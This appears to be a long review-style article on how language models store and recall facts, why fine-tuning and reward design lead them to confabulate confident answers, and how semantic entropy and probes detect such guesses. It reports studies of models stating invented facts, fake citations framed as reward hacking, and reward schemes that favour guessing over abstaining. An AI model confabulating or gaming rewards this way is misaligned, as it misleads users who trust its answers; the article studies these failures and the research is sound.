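One of the study's questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidate answers for Gemma-2-9B included two right ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. Ranking the answers by these probabilities put the right answer above the wrong one in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and ranking by the probability of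 "True", did so in five pairs. Ranking with a probe trained on the model's internal states did so in all eight.

The full study covered three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers at T = 1 and had a language model grade them. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not learn the test answers. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40 percent and ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma.

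For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list, and for 9 percent of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. SliCK would very probably label such facts Unknown. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2 percent with greedy decoding to 23.7 percent. It would have reached 32 percent if the right answer had always been on the list.

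Ranking a supplied answer first is easier than recalling it. The probe may partly be detecting signs that the other answers are wrong rather than knowledge of the right one. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing answers to the same question, but the added answer came from a database while the others came from the model, so the probe might have picked up on differences in form. The results are good evidence that failing to produce an answer in 1,000 samples does not prove a model doesn't know it, though the exact size of the gap is less certain.

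### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

Researchers can't see the internal states of most commercial models, so they have to test those models using only their answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built such a test with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The empty shelves in the title are facts the model never stored, and the lost keys are facts it stored but can't recall.

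The test for storage recreates the conditions in which the model probably encountered the fact during pretraining. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The model receives the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and has to continue it. A second task gives the same passage but ends with a question about the bassist. The fact counts as stored, or "encoded", if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are right. The model has to answer without reasoning first, because it might otherwise work out the name from other facts.

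To test recall, the researchers remove the passage and ask four closed-book questions. Two "direct" questions, in different wordings, ask for the bassist. Two "reverse" questions name Paterson and ask for the band. The researchers ask each question eight times with "thinking", where the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and eight times without. They count the fact as known only if more than half of the model's answers to each of the four questions are right.

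The table gives the results for all 13 models as percentages of the facts. The last three columns divide up the stored facts.

| Model | Stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
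| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored almost all of the facts. With thinking turned off, they failed to recall about 26 and 34 percent of them, and even with it on they missed 11 to 12 percent. The smallest Gemma model had not stored most of the facts. The larger ones had stored far more, but they also had more stored facts that they could not recall.

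Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how they are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. GPT-5 recalled about 65 percent of its stored facts by this standard, but 82.9 percent when only the direct questions counted, which would cut its share of lost keys by about half. A passage of around 100 words may also help a model infer a name it has not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose names that were hard to guess.

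The result also depends on which facts are tested. Developers probably include Wikipedia in nearly all pretraining data, so models should have stored an unusually large share of its facts. A figure of 98 percent for such facts is therefore weak evidence about whether models have stored the birthdays of private people. Where the pretraining text is public, a tester can search it for the answers. *NanoKnow* (2026) did this for nanochat, a set of small open models, and found that models of every size were more accurate on questions whose answers appeared in the text.

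### Popularity and the direction of the question

Calderon and colleagues ranked their Wikipedia pages by page views and compared facts from the most and least popular fifths. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the unpopular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the stored unpopular ones. In the strongest models, popularity affected recall much more than it affected storage. In small models such as Gemma-3-4B, unpopular facts were often not stored at all.

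Nearly all the models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 scored 74 percent on reverse questions and 82.9 percent on direct ones. Earlier researchers had named this the "reversal curse", where a model that learns "A is B" in training often can't answer a question that starts from B. One explanation is that the model stores the link in only one direction.

Calderon and colleagues tested this explanation with multiple-choice versions of the questions. In this format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. They conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions but struggled to produce the answer in one of them. This seems plausible, but the multiple-choice result is not decisive. A model may recognise which of four bands fits a bassist without being able to link the two unaided, and the storage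 tests checked only the direct order.

### How thinking helps recall

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for unpopular pages and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, leaving a 2-point gap between them.

Reasoning helps with these questions even though they need no chain of deductions. With thinking, models trained to reason gave the right answer in a larger share of the eight attempts, so their gain probably doesn't come only from more varied answers producing more lucky hits. In those models, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and less than 20 percent of those they had not stored. In the three larger Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, thinking made at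 least one right answer more likely but consistently right answers less common, so greater variety may explain most of their gain.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA. Sampling more answers without reasoning did not close the gap, so reasoning helped the models produce some correct answers that they almost never gave without it.

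In Gemini-2.5-Flash, part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation, regardless of the text's content. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the SimpleQA questions rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent, and on EntityQuestions from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On SimpleQA, more than about 2,000 tokens of this filler lowered accuracy again, and no amount of it matched real reasoning.

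The rest of the benefit came from related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model named the wrong man. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own list, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth. It answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named another wrong king. Across both sets of questions, supplying the facts improved the model's answers more than equally long filler did.

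The model also invents some of the facts it includes in its reasoning. When all the checkable facts were true, its final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time on SimpleQA and 71.1 percent on EntityQuestions. When at least one was false, the figures fell to 26.4 and 32.2 percent. Some of the difference is probably because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. But when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, the attempts with false facts were still right less often.

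### Choices that change the result

A tester who uses only one prompt may mistake an unlucky prompt for a missing fact. The choice of worked examples in the prompt affected PaLM 2-M enough that SliCK needed ten sets of them. Calderon and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between formal and conversational wordings in any of 104 comparisons. These results are compatible, because a change of wording may help a model recall some facts and keep it from recalling others, leaving the total the same. Wording therefore matters more for judging a single fact than for comparing models.

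Sampling at a low temperature misses answers that the model rarely produces, but taking many samples at a high temperature turns up lucky guesses. If a model knew nothing about a person and chose evenly among ten occupations, 160 samples would almost certainly include the right one, and SliCK would classify the fact as WeaklyKnown. The correct answer may have been lucky in SliCK's real example too, where the model's guesses about Scott McGrew included film director, actor and musician as well as journalist. Record labels and spouses are safer test cases because there are so many possible answers.

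Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, but the expected number of lucky guesses is easy to calculate. *CLADE* (2026) asked a small model to pick, from five options, the disease that a drug treats or must not be used for. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not mention, the model was right 25.1 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. Correcting for guessing gives (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200), so the model knew about 6 percent of these facts. The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the fact is equally likely to guess any option. If some options are easy to rule out, it underestimates how many right answers were guesses.

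SliCK grades by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it has the same words as the reference. Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some right ones. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers by hand, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases, and 4 were more general or more specific than the reference. If a model always wrote "Graz, Austria" instead of "Graz", SliCK would label the fact Unknown even though the model knew it.

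A language model can grade more flexibly, but its grades depend on its own judgement. Calderon and colleagues compared graders based on Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, which agreed on 98.2 percent of answers. One disagreement was over whether "approximately 160 million" was correct when the reference answer was 159.2 million. The study's scoring leaves out answers that the grader can't mark as right or wrong, so a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get a perfect score for that question. These excluded answers were rare in the data, but they could matter for a model that often abstains.

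Whether to let the model think before answering depends on the purpose of the test. Testing without thinking will underestimate what the model has stored, but a model that thinks may work out an answer it never stored, or go wrong because of a fact it invented along the way. Even a model that reasons by default may not recall as much as it could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that four reasoning models did better on factual questions when the prompt told them to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics. Anyone testing a model for a product should therefore use the product's own settings. A developer who wants to know whether pretraining covered a fact should try several prompts, with and without thinking, before deciding that the fact is missing.

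## Predicting what a model answers when it does not know

Most chat models answer even when they have not stored a fact and cannot work it out. Their answers are partly predictable from the fine-tuning data, which shapes the tone and, in simple cases, how often the model gives each wrong answer.

### Copying someone who knows more

Suppose an expert on film writes some of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. One request asks when an obscure director was born, and the expert, who has looked it up, writes "She was born in 1931." The base model never learned the date. The imitation argument then runs as follows:

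1. Training makes the expert's sentence more probable, including the year, and makes alternatives such as "I don't know" less probable.
2. The model can achieve this in two ways. It can memorize this director's birth year, or it can pick up the habit of answering such questions with a definite year.
3. The memorized year helps with one question. The habit helps with every example of the same kind, so each of them strengthens it.
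4. The expert only gave years that she knew, but nothing in her sentences shows this. When a user asks about another director, the model gives a year in the same tone, whether or not it has learned one.

Even perfect imitation would have this result. Let x be an answer and h a piece of information that the expert had and the model lacks, such as the birth year. The best imitation gives x the probability

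P(x) = Σ P(x | h) · P(h), summed over all possible values of h

Drawing an answer from this sum is the same as picking a value of h at random, with the probability the model assigns it, and then writing what the expert would have written if that value were true. A model that assigns equal probability to 40 birth years will state one of them as plainly as the expert stated 1931.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made this argument in 2021. He added that a model may also know more than the person it copies, in which case it learns to act less informed than it is. OpenAI (2022) listed the problem in its launch note for ChatGPT, explaining that the right example answer depends on what the model knows, but the people who wrote the examples relied on what they themselves knew. OpenAI also named two other obstacles: reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training for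 caution made the model decline questions it could answer.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, developed the argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared the base model's knowledge to a graph of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from that graph. A fine-tuning example about the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to state a fact it knows, but if the model doesn't know the title of the Han Solo film, an example that asks for it teaches the model to answer anyway.

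Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote the argument out in full. He argued that a model does little harm by memorizing an answer it didn't know, and that the harm comes when it generalizes from such examples, as developers want it to do in fine-tuning. Both men warned that copying another chatbot's answers carries the same risk, because the two models know different facts. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) later reported such a failure in "student" models trained to imitate a stronger "teacher". The students picked up the teacher's overconfidence, most often on questions of factual recall. But these were questions that the students had previously answered correctly, by majority vote over several attempts, so a complete lack of knowledge can't explain this failure.

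Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that fine-tuning all the parameters may teach the model the new fact. Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with news events showed that this does happen, but a model can learn some facts and the habit of inventing others from the same data. The other objection was based on OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in which the SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and those trained with RL. Another reader replied that the SFT models hallucinated less than the RL models only at the largest size. These figures compare whole stages of training, whereas testing the argument required changing only the examples that the model could not answer.

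### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues did this, and they also made the prediction more exact. When an example is familiar, the base model already links the question to its answer, and fine-tuning can build on that link. When an example is unfamiliar, there is no link to build on. The model can still reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the examples, by learning what the answers to such questions tend to be. The best it can do without using the question at all is the blind guess:

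P_unf = arg min Σ L(P, s_i), summed over the unfamiliar examples

P is a distribution over answers that is the same for every question. s_i is what the training provides for example i, either a target answer in SFT or a reward function in RL. L is the loss, and "arg min" picks the P that makes the sum smallest. Kang and colleagues propose that the model learns this distribution during fine-tuning and falls back on it when a user asks something unfamiliar.

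For SFT, the blind guess is easy to derive. The loss on an example is −log P(y), where y is the target answer. If a share q(y) of the unfamiliar examples has the target y, the average loss is

−Σ q(y) · log P(y)

The average loss is smallest when P(y) = q(y) for every answer, so the blind guess reproduces the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Suppose these are multiple-choice questions with four options, and the target is B in half of them and C in the other half. A model that gives each letter a probability of 25 percent has an average loss of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). The loss is 1.20 if the model gives B 90 percent and C 10 percent, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 if it gives B and C 50 percent each.

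The same calculation explains why an invented answer sounds confident but has arbitrary content. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar examples ask for people's birthdays, and every target is "The birthday is" followed by a date. The blind guess gives the opening words a probability of almost 1, because every target starts with them and none expresses doubt. The dates vary, so each gets a probability of only about 1 in 365. The model therefore writes a fluent, unhedged sentence with a random date, and usually a different date the next time, much as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. The confident tone comes from the wording that all the examples share, so it carries no information about the date.

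In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned from a teacher to look up numbers in a memorized table and pass each one on to the next step. On entries held out from this training, its answers always followed the format, but most of the numbers were wrong. In one case it wrote 0135 where the table had 8135.

### Changing only the unfamiliar examples

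Kang and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. They identified unfamiliar questions by testing the base model with a few solved examples in the prompt. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 70 percent. For TriviaQA, which asks for short answers, they counted a question as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong.

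For MMLU, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of the model. In the first, the targets of both the familiar and unfamiliar examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the familiar targets were spread the same way, but the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both versions favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version moved towards 25 percent for each letter and the second towards 50 percent each for B and C. The researchers checked this separately for questions whose right answer was A, B, C or D. Since the two versions differed only in their unfamiliar examples, neither pretraining nor the familiar examples can explain the second version's preference for B and C.

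For TriviaQA, they fine-tuned three versions:

- The first learned the true answer to every question. It answered most familiar test questions correctly and gave more and more wrong answers as they became less familiar.
- The second learned the true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. It also did well on familiar questions, but with less familiar ones it increasingly said that it didn't know.
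- The third learned "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random. It declined about equally often whether a question was familiar or not.

The first version is the clearest case of the imitation argument, because it learned to make things up even though every example it was trained on was correct. Comparing the second and third versions shows that the model learned when to decline only if the "I don't know" labels matched the gaps in its own knowledge, regardless of how many labels there were.

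### Which answer the reward favours

In reinforcement learning, the model has no target answer to copy, so its blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues compared two reward functions. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0.

Take a multiple-choice question about which the model knows nothing. A guess among four letters is right one time in four, so on average it earns

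0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

This is higher than the −3 for abstaining under the first reward function but lower than the 0 under the second, so the first favours guessing and the second favours abstaining. A random guess on a short-answer question is almost never right, so its average reward is nearly −3. But even a 1 percent chance of being right raises the average to −2.95, so under the first function any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

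More generally, let r be the reward for a right answer, w for a wrong one and a for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right earns more than abstaining, on average, when

p · r + (1 − p) · w > a, or p > (a − w) / (r − w)

Under Kang and colleagues' second reward function, with a reward of 0 for abstaining, the model should answer only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of being right. The table applies the formula to these and other reward functions.

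| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Average reward of a one-in-four guess | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | −3 | −1.75 | 0% |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | −1.75 | 60% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.50 | 50% |
| +1 | −10 | 0 | −7.25 | 91% |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | 0% |

The last row is the usual reward in RL on mathematics and code. It never penalizes a guess, and Kalai and colleagues find the same incentive to guess in the scoring of most benchmarks.

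Llama 2 7B behaved as the calculation predicts. On unfamiliar questions, the models trained with the first reward function increasingly guessed and those trained with the second increasingly abstained, on both MMLU and TriviaQA. But before RL began, the researchers had used SFT to make the models abstain in 50 percent of cases on MMLU and 40 percent on TriviaQA. Such a step may be necessary because, as Goldberg had pointed out, RL can only reinforce answers that the model already gives, so a model that never says "I don't know" cannot learn through RL that this answer is rewarded.

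### Reward models and longer texts

A fixed answer key is not enough to score a biography or a plot summary, and checking every statement is slow and expensive. So developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score that a response deserves. The reward model also has gaps in its knowledge, so Kang and colleagues tested whether it makes blind guesses too.

Reward models based on Llama 2 7B were trained to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. Half of the familiar training examples were correct and half were false. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the predictions for unfamiliar answers moved towards 1, even for false answers. When all the unfamiliar training examples were false, the predictions moved towards 0, even for correct answers.

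Scoring unfamiliar claims too high harms factual accuracy more than scoring them too low, because it rewards the chat model for inventing details rather than for leaving them out. The researchers therefore built a "conservative" reward model. They had Llama 2 7B write the training texts itself, and an automatic fact-checker scored each text, adding 2 points for every true fact and subtracting 3 for every false one. Most of Llama's claims about things it doesn't know are false, so the reward model learned to associate unfamiliar material with low scores. The researchers also trained a standard reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, which could contain true facts unknown to Llama. Unlike the conservative model, the standard one greatly overestimated the scores of texts on unfamiliar subjects.

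They then used both reward models for RL. The table shows the average share of true facts in the resulting texts.

| | SFT only | RL with the standard reward model | RL with the cautious reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The model trained with the cautious reward model stated at least as many true facts as it did after SFT alone, and far fewer false ones, so it did not raise this share just by writing almost nothing. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward model wrote one vague sentence about a series of short films featuring puppets.

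### Tests on newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and each of these models learned a single task. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues ran the closest later test of the SFT prediction in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). They took example answers to general requests and checked which claims the base version of Qwen3-4B could recall. They then made three versions of this data and fine-tuned the model on each. For each version, they rewrote the same 1,777 answers and included 302 refusals. Of the claims that required factual knowledge, the model knew all in the first version, half in the second and none in the third.

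When Becker and colleagues asked for biographies of 500 people, the first model refused 214 times, the second 13 times and the third 4 times. In the biographies the models wrote, evidence supported 51.8, 39.5 and 39.1 percent of the claims. The blind guess is a good explanation for the refusals. In the first version of the data, refusal was the only response paired with missing knowledge, while the other two versions also contained many confident claims that the model could not have known. One weakness of the test is that the answers also got shorter, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first version to 12.6 in the third. Becker and colleagues also tested only one base model.

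Fine-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters also produce the form of an answer without the content. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8 percent before fine-tuning and 56.7 percent after it. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the fine-tuned models but not in the base models. We would expect this from the imitation argument if fine-tuning taught the models that good answers cite sources but did not teach them the sources. But the study did not vary the training, and Naboulsi accepts that the models may have been following the instruction to cite.

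Several RL experiments have tested the prediction about rewards. *KARL* (2026) used the standard reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, on short factual questions. The model's accuracy rose, and it stopped abstaining. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that standard RL can cut a model's refusals by more than 80 percent on mathematics problems that have no answer.

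Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. A right answer scored +1, abstaining scored 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence was above λ / (1 + λ). Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5 points, it abstained on 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones, and its errors fell below 2 percent. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a milder version of the same trade-off on competition mathematics.

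The formula does not always predict which questions a model will decline. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used the same kind of reward to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The model's initial success rate was 70.1 percent, so for an average problem, abstaining should earn more reward on average than answering once the penalty exceeds 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.3 points. At a penalty of about 3, the model continued to answer, which they attribute to its success rate rising during training. At a penalty of about 9, it declined almost every problem, including ones it could have solved. It had learned one policy for all problems instead of separating those it could solve from those it could not.

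In another case, a model answered more questions than its reward required. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model can get the full reward by never answering. Yet after training with this reward, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before, declined 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and mostly those it would have got wrong. According to the study, training finds the smallest change in behaviour that earns the reward, and a model that already answers some questions correctly can keep those answers. A model's behaviour after training therefore depends on its behaviour beforehand as well as on the reward.

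The evidence on the largest commercial models is indirect. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 of them that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent confident. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 percent of the questions, though more than 10 percent of their answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards giving any answer over abstaining. Their explanation fits the calculation, but they could not test it by changing the models' training.

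### Wrong answers that are not blind guesses

Reinforcement learning can turn a model's arbitrary guess into a fixed error. Atmakuru and Goyal, in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), studied six open reasoning models with up to 30 billion parameters. The reward depended only on the final answer, so training also reinforced false statements in the reasoning when the answer happened to be right. In later multiple-choice tests, the models chose such statements 4.83 percentage points more often than before, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training. The increase was almost the same when the model had retracted the statement in its reasoning. The models also became less likely to abstain on these points, by 7.23 percent on average. The effect is small, and picking a false statement from a list is not the same as volunteering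 it. But a model that has memorized its own false statement may repeat it consistently, which would make it a fixed error rather than a confabulation.

Other errors occur even though the model has the facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), gave GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. In a simple example, the model has to choose whether a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity is Einstein or Fermi. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37.2 percent in the hardest setting. In many cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact by itself. Hu and colleagues argue that a strong association, such as the one between relativity and Einstein, can override the information in the question. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget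 facts it had, and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes that this causes many of these errors.

Even on unfamiliar questions, a model can be more confident than a blind guess would justify. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained a small model on invented biographies, then tested it on people not in them. Its loss was higher than if it had spread its probability as widely as its ignorance warranted, because it put too much probability on particular wrong details.

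Most real questions are also only partly unfamiliar. A model that has never come across an Italian painter can still guess from his name that he was born in Italy, so its answer depends on the question, unlike a blind guess. Kang and colleagues say their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and leaves partly unfamiliar ones open. They also trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, which may have made it harder for the model to memorize new facts. The experiments that directly change the unfamiliar examples or the reward use models with at most a few billion parameters, and those that vary the penalty for errors mostly use mathematics and logic, where a model can work out the answer. Nobody has yet published a test that changes only the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data of a leading commercial model.

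## Detecting guesses by asking again and by asking about invented things

A blind guess often changes when someone asks the same question again, as DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai's birthday did. Asking again can therefore expose guesses even when the person asking doesn't know the correct answer.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Comparing the answers word for word would give false alarms, because a model can phrase one answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured disagreement between meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

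1. The tester puts the same question to the model ten times at temperature 1.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other.
3. The tester calculates the entropy over the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

In the simplest version, p(C) is the share of the samples that fall into group C, and the semantic entropy is

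SE = −Σ p(C) · ln p(C), summed over all groups

The result is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if no two do. Another version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave their tokens and performs about equally well.

The table shows a settled answer and a guess. The first question comes from the study, and the second is about Clara Voss, the invented botanist from the earlier SliCK example. The counts are illustrative.

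| Question | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of which European country is fado the national music? | Portugal 10 | −1 · ln 1 | 0 |
| Where was Clara Voss born? | Vienna 4, Graz 3, Linz 2, Munich 1 | 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 | 1.28 |

If one of the ten fado answers had been "Spain", the entropy would have been 0.33, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. The score also applies to the question as a whole, so a high score flags all ten answers about Clara Voss, including the three that correctly say "Graz".

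Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on 30 combinations of chat models and question sets. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. In a separate comparison, such classifiers did worse when the test questions came from a different set than their training questions.

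Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. For biographies by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to GPT-4 again. The method can also group answers wrongly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported a confabulation.

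### Why agreement goes with accuracy

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the method works. Suppose that on certain questions a base model gives its favourite answer 70 percent of the time, but that answer is right for only 60 percent of the questions. The model could then reduce its loss by moving some probability away from its favourite answers, and pretraining should already have made such a simple improvement. A base model's agreement with itself should therefore match its accuracy, provided that it can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes the first word. The paper fully proves only part of this argument, but its experiments support the conclusion. In samples of 50 answers per question from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well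 calibrated, even the small ones.

The argument extends to SFT, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but not to preference training or RL, which use different losses. Many of the chat models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated than the version with preference training. So if nine out of ten answers from a chat model agree, the chance that they are right may be well below 90 percent. Semantic entropy can still rank the questions usefully, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

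### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy detects confabulations, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. If a model repeats a popular misconception, its ten answers match and the entropy is 0. The misconception also passes a simpler filter that asks twice and withholds the answer unless both replies match.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost from the definition, because the samples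 for those errors agree. The trend with size is more worrying because it implies that self-consistent errors make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

The share can be large in newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. For between 39 and 99 percent of the questions the models got wrong, all the sampled answers fell into a single group. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. On closed-book questions about finance and law, it was 0.51, hardly better than chance.

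Some of this failure comes from how the answers were grouped. The 99 percent was for summaries of financial texts, where two paragraphs can look alike but differ in a crucial number. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by overall similarity instead of checking whether each implied the other. Replacing the fixed groups with a graded measure of similarity raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on these summaries from 0.49 to 0.75. Li and Du also replace fixed groups with partial membership, because the usual procedure can group the same answers differently depending on their order.

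Token probabilities help detect some of the remaining errors, because a model can repeat an answer while giving its tokens only moderate probability. A score based on these probabilities beat standard semantic entropy on all seven sets for GPT-5.4, reaching 0.72 on the closed-book questions. But depending on the set, 21 to 56 percent of the wrong answers that fell into one group looked more certain by this score than a typical right answer.

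A second model can catch errors that the first one repeats. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to another model and trained a probe on that model's internal states. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method requires labelled examples and access to both models' internal states, which most users of commercial models do not have.

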